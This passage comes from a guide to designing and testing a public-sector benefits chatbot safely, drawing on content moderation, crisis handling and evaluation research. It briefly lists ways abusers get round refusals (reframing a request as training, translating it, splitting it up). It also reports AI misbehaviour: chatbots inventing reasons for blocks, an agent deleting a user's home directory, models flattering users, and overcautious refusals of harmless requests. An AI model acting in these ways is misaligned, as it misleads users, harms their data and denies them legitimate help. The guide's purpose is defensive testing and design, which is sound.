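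Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that contractors later received new guidelines, which again listed acceptable and unacceptable content. Examples are still a good way to write rules, because a general ban on "inappropriate" conversation would leave each contractor to guess what it prohibited.

The benefits agency could write a rule in the same form:

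- **Rule:** The assistant doesn't tell people whether they qualify for a benefit.
- **Acceptable:** "Savings above £10,000 usually stop you claiming. Injury compensation can be an exception."
- **Unacceptable:** "You have £12,000, so you can't claim."
- **Borderline:** A claimant asks, "So I'd be wasting my time?" The assistant shouldn't agree. It should explain the exceptions and offer an adviser.

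In the borderline case, a simple "yes" would break the rule without mentioning eligibility. Meta's rules prohibited definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice with wording such as "I recommend". If the agency's filter only looked for phrases like that, it would also miss the "yes".

### Severity and escalation

Platforms may investigate a post reported as hate speech or misinformation before removing it, but take down a copyright violation immediately. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no such distinction in the policies of 14 generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. The main exception was illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, which OpenAI reports to an American child protection organisation.

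Some companies vary the penalty. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists warning the user, blocking the reply, preventing the user from sharing the conversation and, for egregious behaviour, banning the account. These steps deal with users who misbehave, but an agency whose assistant has made a mistake also needs to decide who will help the claimant and how soon.

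| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The assistant gives the wrong opening hours | The product team corrects them within a week |
| Serious | It gives the wrong appeal deadline | An adviser contacts the claimant within a day, and the team looks for others who got the same date |
| Critical | A claimant reports that her partner is reading her conversations | A named member of staff responds within an hour and can switch off saved conversations for everyone |
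| Immediate danger | A claimant says that she is about to harm herself | The assistant follows its crisis procedure |

Looking for other affected people is important because a chatbot can repeat its errors. A platform that removes a harmful post has dealt with at least that copy, but telling one claimant the correct deadline doesn't help the next person who asks the chatbot. Carozza and Nossel warn that chatbots must not regenerate material that a company has removed for good reason. The agency should therefore keep a serious case open until it has fixed the cause and retested the chatbot with several wordings of the original question.

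### Reports, blocks and appeals

On a platform, people who see a harmful post can report it, and people whose posts are removed can often appeal. Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago found much less provision for either in the policies they collected for 14 tools in late 2024. Only five tools explained how to report problematic output in general, and only five clearly described an appeal short of legal action. Most of those appeals applied to account restrictions, not to blocked requests or deleted output.

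The researchers then studied what users said about blocks. They found 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in creative tasks, such as writing stories or making pictures, and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. The posts covered six tools, and users of each gave examples of it blocking malicious requests, which some welcomed.

Many others described harmless requests that failed. An image generator rejected "headshot", apparently because it can mean a shooting as well as a portrait. Someone drawing foxes lost one picture out of four, and ChatGPT couldn't explain why when asked. Other users said that chatbots gave made-up reasons. Users of five tools complained of unclear explanations, often just a generic notice or a sentence like "I can't assist with that request". One person had to imagine rewriting a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter, and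 another stopped using the tool for fear of more warnings.

These numbers don't measure how often the tools block harmless requests, because people are more likely to post about a frustrating block than a successful picture. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier. But they show a fault that better models won't necessarily fix. If a separate filter blocks a message, the model may have no information about why, and if asked for an explanation it may make one up. The filter itself has to pass a reason to the interface.

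Models also refuse evasively, as Gemma did in the test of race and dialect, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found this increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. Meta's rules deliberately allowed a chatbot to answer a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with one of her holding an enormous fish. That is harmless enough, but a claimant who asks when the deadline is and gets general advice instead may not realise that the assistant has refused, and so can't appeal.

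The benefits assistant should therefore tell claimants when it has blocked a question, give a broad reason and offer to send the question to an adviser. The University of Chicago summary of the study also recommends warnings instead of blocks where possible. A claimant with a month to appeal a benefits decision needs an answer within days, whereas one ChatGPT user waited five months to recover an account.

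Reporting is harder to copy from platforms because nobody else sees a private conversation. The mother whose son asks about her savings can't report an answer she never saw. The agency needs a way for advisers, charities and the appeals office to report suspected mistakes, even when they don't have a copy of the conversation.

### Finding new harms on social media

People also complain about AI where its makers aren't looking. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model identified 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, including anxiety about what AI might do. It then summarised each post, grouped the topics into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned the posts to them.

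The researchers, most of them at Google, built these categories without starting from an existing harm taxonomy, then compared them with the 24 types of risk in a taxonomy by experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The new categories fully covered 13 types, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. They also included harms that the expert taxonomy lacked, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Other posts described job interviews conducted by AI with no adjustments for disabled applicants, and an AI agent that deleted a user's home directory.

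To check the first step, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. The model had classified 84 of the 100 correctly. Of the posts it accepted, 70% described a harm, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 may not describe one. The model found 97% of the harmful experiences and worries in the sample.

That 97% probably overstates the model's performance. Half the sample came from accepted posts, but the model rejected about nine in ten posts overall. The published figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample described a harm. If the same proportion held across all rejected posts, the model would have missed about 100,000 posts describing harms and found only about 80% of them. These estimates are rough because they rest on one missed post, but a team shouldn't assume that the search catches nearly everything.

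Sorting the posts was also difficult. In a sample of 60, the two researchers agreed on only 71.7% of the posts before discussing them. The model's category labels matched their agreed answers 89.2% of the time. The largest category, user frustration, applied to 45% of posts and included many routine complaints.

Rowe and colleagues claim that their method cuts the time needed to detect harms "from months to days", but they didn't time it against another method. Their best evidence comes from August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, a model that some users had become attached to. Posts expressing grief rose within days. But the researchers analysed them much later, already knowing what had happened. A team watching at the time would still have had to notice the rise and work out its cause, so it's unclear how much faster the method is.

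Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, which makes them a poor sample of benefit claimants. Also, more than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing. The agency would learn more by using the same method on complaints and advisers' notes, with personal details removed. If it found a cluster, such as five people who all mention the same wrong date, it could then test the assistant and speak to some of those people.

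### Abusers change their methods

Platforms expect people to look for ways around every safeguard. François describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which platforms identify manipulators, who then refine their methods to avoid detection. The most determined manipulators come back after a platform closes their accounts. Stamos lists threat research among the main jobs in trust and safety, separate from handling everyday reports. Threat researchers study networks of abusers and look for new patterns.

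All 14 tools in the Chicago study ban attempts to get around their restrictions, but a ban won't stop someone who plans to break it. A chatbot also lets an abuser test wording in private and with little effort. If the benefits assistant refuses to write a message asking for somebody's bank details, a fraudster can call it a training exercise, translate the request or ask for one sentence at a time. After blocking one version, the team should try several others, and repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

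Because abusers adapt, a company is also limited in how much it can explain. The University of Chicago suggests publishing lists of banned terms, which would help the person who typed "headshot" but also show an abuser which words to avoid. The agency could explain the reason without revealing the exact trigger: "I can't write messages that ask for bank details. If you need to update yours, here is how." This lets an honest claimant continue without telling a fraudster much of use.

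Companies can detect some repeat abuse by sharing information. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, maintains databases of digital fingerprints (hashes) that let platforms recognise terrorist material already found elsewhere. Vykhrest complains that companies took years to set this up. Hashes are much less useful against generative AI. Stamos points out that a newly generated image has no known hash. Platforms also can't use hashes to identify a fraudster's aims in a newly written message. Chatbot companies may therefore benefit more from sharing descriptions of abusers' methods than from sharing copies of the material abusers produce.

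### How far the social media comparison holds

The World Economic Forum argues that although the risks of chatbots may be new, the practices for addressing them aren't. It cites platforms' long experience of limiting harmful content while protecting people's access to information, and says that chatbots can be assessed, and their trade-offs weighed, in the same way as any new feature. This is a good argument for copying the process, but it is less persuasive about the tools and the results.

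The most obvious difference from a platform is that a chatbot produces the content. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that this is a different moral, ethical and technical question from letting a user post something, and that the law hasn't settled it. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts broadly agree chatbots won't get the protection American law gives platforms for users' posts. Yet users of 12 of the 14 tools in the Chicago study were told that they were ultimately responsible for the input, the output and its use.

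A company also has more control over content it produces itself. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes how companies can build limits into a model, add a filter, restrict how people may use the model or refuse to host it. The agency can change the assistant's instructions before anyone asks a question, while a platform usually sees a post only after someone has written it, so the agency has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place.

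Trust and safety work is a less useful guide to harm that builds up slowly. Moderators can often judge a post on its own, but a chatbot may do harm through dozens of conversations that each look acceptable. Rowe and colleagues note that pre-launch measures often can't predict harms that develop over long periods. The agency would have to link a claimant's conversations to notice that she kept coming back and finally gave up, but linking them would create a record that an abusive partner could read. It could instead ask each person whether this is their first attempt and offer an adviser if it isn't.

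A deeper objection is that platforms' trust and safety practices often failed. Meta had lengthy public rules and an independent Oversight Board, but in August 2026 it agreed to sweeping changes to protect children, according to *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026). Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal* puts the settlement with 29 states at $17.1 billion. The New Mexico Department of Justice separately won a $942 million judgment that includes five years of supervised reform.

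The New Mexico case helps explain why moderation wasn't enough, although a settlement doesn't prove every allegation. The state based its case on Meta's own conduct rather than on how it moderated posts. Among other things, it alleged that Meta had called its platforms safe despite internal warnings, and that its recommendation systems had steered children towards harm. Better moderators couldn't have corrected either problem. Similarly, a perfect reporting system wouldn't help the benefits agency much if the agency had closed its telephone line to save money and left claimants with no other source of advice.

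Trust and safety teams also depend on executives who may see them as a cost. Stamos describes a profession "in crisis", with Google cutting about a third of Jigsaw, its unit for online threats, and other companies reducing their teams in 2024 and 2025. This is a reason to copy the teams' practices but not how they are organised. The agency could protect the budget for handling reports and let the person in charge of that work stop the assistant without a minister's approval.

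### The case for outside auditing

Belli (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that an overlooked lesson from social media is that companies shouldn't check their own safety. Belli co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics in 2017, when social media companies were starting to let outside researchers see internal data. Because that access was voluntary, the companies could take it away. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising in 2021, Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

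Chatbots are harder for outsiders to study than social media, because researchers can collect public posts but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, but this is slow and may reveal medical details or secrets. Belli argues that current laws on AI testing still let companies choose the test, define harmful behaviour and publish the results without outside confirmation.

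Belli prefers the model of European food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities inspect and take samples. Food is easier to test in one respect, because inspectors can measure contamination, whereas people disagree about when a companion chatbot has become manipulative. Much of the benefits assistant's work can be checked more like food, since testers can confirm whether it gives the correct appeal deadline and whether a screen reader announces it.

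Auditors can also check these things without reading anyone's conversations. The agency could let a university and a disability organisation question the assistant while posing as invented claimants, choose their own tests and publish what they find. The agency would need to get the supplier's permission in the contract and promise access for a fixed period, so that nobody could withdraw it after a bad result.

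## Turning a list of harms into design changes

By now the agency has a table of harms, diagrams of how they could happen and findings from trials with claimants. It can't fix everything before launch, so it has to decide which harms to address first and where to interrupt the pathway to each one.

### Ranking the harms

A team should rank harms by how severe they are, how many people they reach, whether anyone can undo them, and who bears them. The last matters because some people have less to fall back on, and others, like the mother whose son asks about her savings, bear a risk without benefiting. The figures below are invented and assume 50,000 users a month.

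| Harm | Severity | Reach per month | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A violent partner reads a saved conversation | Could be fatal | 5 people | No | People already in danger at home |
| The assistant gives the wrong appeal deadline | Months of lost income | 65 people | Yes, if the agency accepts late appeals | Claimants, and screen-reader users at twice the rate |
| The assistant gives the wrong opening hours | A wasted journey | 500 people | Mostly | Anyone who visits an office |

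If five of 50,000 users are harmed, the rate is 0.01%, which would look negligible in a monthly report. But if only 50 users live with a partner who checks their tablet, the harm reaches 10% of them. The overall rate would also fall if the agency attracted more users who live alone, although nobody in danger would be safer. The risk priority number can hide a grave harm in a similar way.

The agency could therefore first require a design change for every harm that is both grave and irreversible, however few people it affects, and then rank the rest by severity, reach and who bears them. But almost any product could contribute to a death by some route, so this rule could use up the whole budget. The team can limit the rule to cases where every step leading to the harm is something people already do, such as looking through a partner's tablet.

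### Where to cut a pathway

The table applies eight kinds of change to the assistant's two most serious pathways.

| Change | Wrong deadline | Saved conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the feature | Send all deadline questions to the appeals page | Never save conversations |
| Restrict its scope | Quote the rule but never calculate a date | Save single answers, not whole conversations |
| Change the instructions | Tell the model to ask which benefit the person means | No effect |
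| Add a filter | Block any time limit that isn't on the source page | No effect |
| Change a default | Show the official passage without a click | Turn saving off unless the claimant turns it on |
| Add a confirmation step | Ask the claimant to check the date on her letter | Before saving, warn that anyone with the password can read it |
| Hand over to a person | Offer an adviser if the deadline may have passed | Offer a private call with a trained adviser |
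| Offer a remedy | Accept late appeals from people the assistant misled | Help her secure the account, though he may already have read it |

Never saving conversations protects the woman most reliably, because it works whatever her partner knows or guesses. A team may try instructions and filters first because they are quick to change, but neither helps with the saved conversation.

Dropping deadline answers would be harder to justify, because claimants need to know their deadlines and some would guess. The assistant could instead quote the rule, such as "one month from the date on your decision letter", without working out a date. This would prevent arithmetic mistakes, but the quoted rule could still be wrong if it came from an outdated page.

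### Layers that fail together

No single change works every time, so teams combine several. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for MITRE, applies the "Swiss cheese model" from accident research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The report draws on 52 chatbot incidents and lists 30 mitigations. Most act at one of six points: when the system reads the question, matches it to an approved answer, generates text, checks that text automatically, sends it to a human reviewer, or shows it to the user.

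Suppose the assistant compares its draft with the guidance page, a second model does the same, and the claimant follows the link and reads the page herself. If each check misses 10% of wrong deadlines, and the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose 5% of wrong deadlines come from an outdated page. All three checks rely on that page, so they all miss those errors. At least 5% of wrong deadlines get through, which is 50 times as many as the calculation predicted.

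One of the report's own suggestions has this weakness. To reduce bad advice, Stanley and Lettie propose asking several language models and returning the majority answer, but models that read the same old page will probably make the same mistake. The appeals office's reports of late appeals would be a better extra layer because they don't depend on the page.

Some layers may prevent little harm. After New York City's chatbot contradicted the city's own policies, the city added a disclaimer to the website. Stanley and Lettie note that controlled studies don't support the idea that disclaimers encourage responsible use, and that cautious wording within an answer may work better. They also relied on their own reasoning to match some mitigations to risks, so a team should measure whether a mitigation works in its product.

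### Requirements with an owner and a test

The agency can write each change as a requirement, with someone who answers for it and a test that the assistant could fail.

| Pathway | Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | The assistant quotes a time limit only from a page that the policy team has confirmed in the past 30 days | Head of policy | Let a test page expire and ask about it in ten ways. The assistant must give no time limit and offer the telephone number |
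| Wrong deadline | Each time limit appears with its source passage, which people can reach by keyboard and screen reader | Lead designer | Screen-reader users find the passage and state the time limit |
| Wrong deadline | The appeals office reports any late appeal that mentions the assistant within one working day | Head of appeals | Submit an invented late appeal and time the report |
| Wrong deadline | The agency accepts a late appeal if the assistant gave the wrong time limit | Head of appeals | Staff decide an invented case from the record of the answer |
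| Saved conversation | The assistant saves nothing to the account or device unless the claimant turns saving on | Lead engineer | Ask about single-parent benefits, close the assistant, then search the tablet, account and email for traces |
| Saved conversation | One button clears the conversation immediately | Lead designer | Press it during an answer, then try the back button and a second device |

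A requirement such as "The assistant must be safe for survivors of abuse" is too vague to test. Requirements also need owners, because three departments run the guidance page, the interface and the appeals process. IREX's *Safety-by-Design in AI-Powered Tools* (2026), a training guide from an international development nonprofit, recommends defining responsibilities across technical, legal and operational teams.

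Many designers seem to work without this kind of structure. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* (2025) reports a survey of designers of consumer products in the United States. Fifty of the 96 said their teams discussed ethics and harm only occasionally or never, and four said their teams did so daily. Thirty-nine felt very or extremely confident about identifying harm, but 45 said that considering it was slightly easy at best. Extreme confidence was most common among the least experienced designers.

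The most common barriers were conflicting goals (65 designers), a lack of time or resources (61) and a lack of knowledge or training (57). Seventy designers wanted tools or checklists, even though researchers had already catalogued dozens of ethical design methods. This suggests that designers may need time and authority more than they need new checklists. One participant described weighing up "the personal cost of speaking up" whenever they noticed a problem. If someone is already responsible for a requirement, a designer can cite it instead of starting an argument alone.

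The survey took place in mid-2023 and included no questions specifically about AI. The designers also chose to take part, so they may care more about harm than most of their colleagues.

### Detecting and answering a crisis

Some claimants will tell the assistant that they want to die, perhaps in the same message as a question about rent. The agency needs a procedure for responding, which the law may require, even though it never meant to offer counselling.

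The model may detect distress itself. A separate classifier, usually a smaller model, can also scan the conversation for signs of risk. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that triggers a banner with helplines for the user's country.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that Ash's classifier had missed. The model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Both the classifier and the model failed in the other three, which all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

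The second layer clearly helped, but the audit may have missed other failures. A language model chose which conversations the clinicians read, so they wouldn't have seen a case that this model also overlooked. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the classifier didn't flag later messages that used only the code.

To check for such cases, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered help in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash probably fails in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved such a risk, so Ash could fail about half the people who need help and still be within this limit.

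A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. In the random sample, the language model flagged 11 conversations, six of them correctly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 100 of the agency's 50,000 monthly conversations involve a risk of suicide. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 95 correct alarms and 499 false ones. Showing a helpline number to 499 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do a lot. The agency should therefore show the number readily and have a person review the case before doing anything more intrusive.

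*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* explains that an adequate reply must recognise a crisis, clarify whether the danger is immediate, and direct the person to suitable help outside the chatbot. *DistressBench* (2026) tests 25 leading models on 718 conversations by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% on de-escalation. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, they left out at least one necessary resource or safety step in 35.3% of conversations.

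To keep that step from depending on the model's wording, the agency can have the interface show a fixed panel whenever the classifier or the model detects a risk. The panel would give a 24-hour helpline, the emergency number and a button to reach an adviser. Clinicians should approve the text, and screen readers must announce it. The assistant's reply can be short: "I'm sorry things are so hard. Are you in danger right now? You can call the number below at any hour. I can still help with your rent."

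The benefits assistant shouldn't try to act as a counsellor. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered useful crisis resources but couldn't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. The assistant's job is easier if it only informs and refers.

During office hours, a trained adviser can take over and decide whether to call the emergency services. At night, the button should show when an adviser will be available and direct the claimant to the helpline.

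OpenAI also lets adults choose someone to alert, as described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff aim to review the case within an hour, before the contact is notified. The contact receives a brief message without any of the conversation. This might save a life, but a controlling partner could insist on being the contact. The agency would be safer letting the claimant and an adviser decide whom to call.

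### When conversations get longer

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

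In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). That October, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI also reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable in long conversations.

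In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. It reported that safe responses about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. A success rate above 95% can't rise by 50%, so OpenAI must have used harder tests or measured improvement differently.

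Anthropic found a similar difference between short and long exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk but in only 86% of longer scenarios. The older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of the longer scenarios. Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations that earlier versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

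The companies designed these tests themselves, and experts don't always agree on the right answer. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Even a low failure rate can affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them would be 1.35 million people a week.

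Outside tests also show that models have improved but still fall short in some cases. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations simulated by the nonprofit Transluce. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six models had trouble with subtle or slowly emerging risks.

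The agency could add a simple protection by keeping the crisis panel visible for the rest of the conversation once it has appeared. Ordinary code can do this, so the protection doesn't depend on what the model retains after 40 messages.

The agency's head of safeguarding could be responsible for this requirement. For the test, the agency could borrow from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which used simulated people whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate and who differed in how openly they spoke. Those with no risk would reveal false alarms. The agency should add a simulated claimant who mentions suicide early and then asks dozens of ordinary benefits questions. The test shouldn't require detection at an exact message, because clinicians in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) agreed on where the risk began in only 61.3% of conversations.

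### When one protection weakens another

**Age checks.** Anthropic asks Claude.ai users to confirm that they are 18 or over, and its classifiers flag people who later say they are younger. This requires little personal information, but a child can lie. Checking identity documents or faces is harder to evade, but it collects sensitive data and shuts out people who have no documents or can't use the camera. A strict check would also stop the 12-year-old who interprets for her parents. The agency should skip the check and make the assistant suitable for children. The case for checking age is much stronger for a companion chatbot whose relationship with a child could itself be harmful.

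**Saved history.** OpenAI keeps notes for a limited time to help ChatGPT recognise danger that develops over several conversations. The benefits assistant should still carry nothing over between conversations by default, because some claimants share accounts, even though it will miss some people whose despair becomes clear only after several visits.

A claimant still needs a way to prove that the assistant misled her. The assistant could show a short code beside each time limit, and the agency could store the answer's wording and date under that code, without her name or question. She can write the code down, or leave no record if she prefers.

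**Warnings.** Microsoft's *Types of AI harm* recommends a permanent disclaimer and "friction points" that make people check an answer before acting on it. But Stanley and Lettie warn that people may ignore a disclaimer, or check everything and gain nothing from the chatbot. Repeated warnings also lengthen replies, making them harder to follow for people who have poor memories or hear the replies read aloud. The agency could put one general notice at the start and save specific warnings for serious mistakes, such as "Check the date on your letter before relying on this."

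**Refusals.** Ash produced much less harmful content than the general-purpose models in the same study. But it directly answered only about 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while the three GPT-5 models answered all of them. Ash's caution could leave a worried relative without basic information. Filters also already block some groups' harmless questions more often than others'.

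A claimant who asks how to have her benefit paid to her sister may be going into hospital, or she may be planning to kill herself. If she shows no other sign of distress, the assistant should explain the rule. If she has mentioned suicide earlier in the conversation, it should ask whether she is safe and offer an adviser before it discusses the payment.

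## Testing before launch and deciding whether to release

Each of the agency's requirements comes with a test that the assistant could fail. The team also has to estimate how often the assistant fails, because passing every test once wouldn't show that it is ready for 50,000 users a month. Someone needs the power to delay the launch if the assistant fails too often.

### From pathway to test

The table shows how five kinds of test apply to the assistant's two most serious pathways. Red teaming means trying to make a product fail or do harm.

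| Test | Wrong deadline | Saved conversation | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Ask 300 questions with known answers | Ask who else can read the chat, and check that the reply is true | How the assistant handles questions nobody thought to write |
| Simulated users | A model plays a claimant who switches benefits halfway through | A model plays a woman who asks how to hide her questions | How real people react |
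| Red teaming | Try to make the assistant invent an extension | Give a tester the shared tablet for ten minutes and see what he finds | How often the failure would happen |
| Trials with claimants | People find their deadline, then explain what they would do next | People clear a conversation before handing over the tablet | Rare failures |
| Limited release | Compare late appeals among users and non-users | Don't use it to look for this harm, because it would put people in danger | Harm that nobody reports or that appears later |

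Fixed prompts are easy to rerun after every change, but their usefulness depends on how the answers are marked. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on voting rules in ten American states. They wrote a full answer to each ordinary question in advance, including deadlines and exceptions, and kept a separate category for answers that were basically correct but could still get a voter turned away. Of the answers in English, 12% were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were unclear or incomplete. Marking answers only as right or wrong could have hidden the second, larger group. The benefits assistant could make a similar mistake by telling someone "You have one month to appeal" without explaining that the month starts on the date printed on the letter.

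Conversations with simulated users can reveal problems that single prompts do not. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models responded appropriately to 99.8% and 100% of 600 single prompts about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of political manipulators, the same models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. The two tests covered different kinds of request, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference.

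When a product refers users to help also matters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the chat app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred these users to outside help at similar rates overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn, which an average over the whole conversation would hide. A simulated user keeps talking for as long as the test requires, whereas a real claimant might give up after two replies.

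Red teamers should try innocent questions as well as malicious ones. Google's guidance for developers points out that a harmless input can produce a harmful output. For example, "My sister died yesterday. Does her housing benefit stop?" might get a cheerful reply that congratulates the user on checking early. Because red teamers choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble, the failure rate they find is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

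Trials with claimants, including the accessibility trials, show what people do with an answer. This matters because a chatbot's mistakes don't always leave people worse informed. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that about one in eight voters turned to chatbots for answers around a British election. It found little evidence that the chatbots made people less informed about politics and current affairs. This gives the agency little reassurance, because voters hear about political issues from many sources, but a claimant may have only the assistant to tell her when to appeal.

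A limited release to a small group reveals questions and habits that no tester predicted, but it is poor at finding rare harms. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, a release to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including a case. A limited release can also end before a harm appears. If the product gives someone the wrong appeal deadline in the first week, she may not miss her appeal until a month later, so a two-week trial would count her as a satisfied user.

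### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the assistant answers 300 independent test questions without giving a wrong deadline. It could still have a failure rate of about 1%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01, or 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation. If claimants asked 50,000 questions about deadlines in a month, a failure rate of 1% would mean 500 wrong answers.

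If only 30 of the 300 questions represent deaf claimants whose first language is a sign language, and the assistant passes all 30, the upper limit for this group is about 10%.

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An assistant that failed this group 5% of the time would still pass all 30 tests about one time in five. A team that reported only the total would greatly overstate how certain it could be about these claimants.

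A small group needs as many tests as a large one for the same assurance. This is practical with invented claimants, as in the matched-prompt tests. Ten groups would need 3,000 questions, and software can check most of the dates. But the agency can't recruit 300 deaf claimants for a trial, so it should publish the upper limit beside the score and rely more on protections that work even when the answer is wrong, such as accepting late appeals.

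The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real questions. Thirty questions in ten wordings each are not 300 independent tests, because the assistant may make the same mistake every time, as Claude did in Simpson and colleagues' spacecraft test. If staff write all the questions, a perfect score applies only to the kinds of question that staff ask.

Repeating a test can make a weak product look good. An assistant with a failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 questions. If the team tries ten fresh sets without changing the assistant, it has about a 40% chance of at least one perfect score. The team should record every attempt. After a repair, it should test with new questions, since a developer may have fixed only the answers that failed.

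### Why the finished product needs its own tests

Researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send it questions directly. This is faster than typing into a chat window, but the results may not match what users see.

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API across seven versions of these chatbots and nine sets of questions. The chat interfaces also gave less consistent results when the researchers repeated a question.

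The difference could lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat interface (90.8% to 93.9%). The researchers tried to reproduce the interface results by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. The average size of the accuracy gap between the API and the interface barely changed, falling from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers couldn't confirm that both routes always used the same model, so some of the gap may come from different models rather than the layers around them.

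The difference between API and chat app results varies in direction, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a few points. Kirgis and colleagues scored models on behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat app. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app, so an API test would have made it look safer than it was.

The election results for five of the six models may differ from what people would see in the companies' own apps, because De la Fuente and colleagues reached those models through an API. They warn that the API may lack the apps' instructions, filters and election safeguards. Anthropic says its website, Claude.ai, has a system prompt with instructions to be politically neutral and a banner that directs American voters to a nonpartisan source of voting information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave accurate and complete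 answers to 64% of the ordinary questions in English, but someone using the website might also have seen the banner.

That 64% is therefore not a fair score for Claude.ai. But the benefits agency is buying access to a model, probably through an API, and shouldn't assume that it will get the safeguards in the supplier's own app. A poor API result suggests which safeguards the agency will have to build itself.

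The agency should run its final tests on the complete assistant, through the same web page and microphone that claimants will use. A test that starts with typed text can't detect speech recognition errors, such as "housing" being transcribed as "how's it".

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

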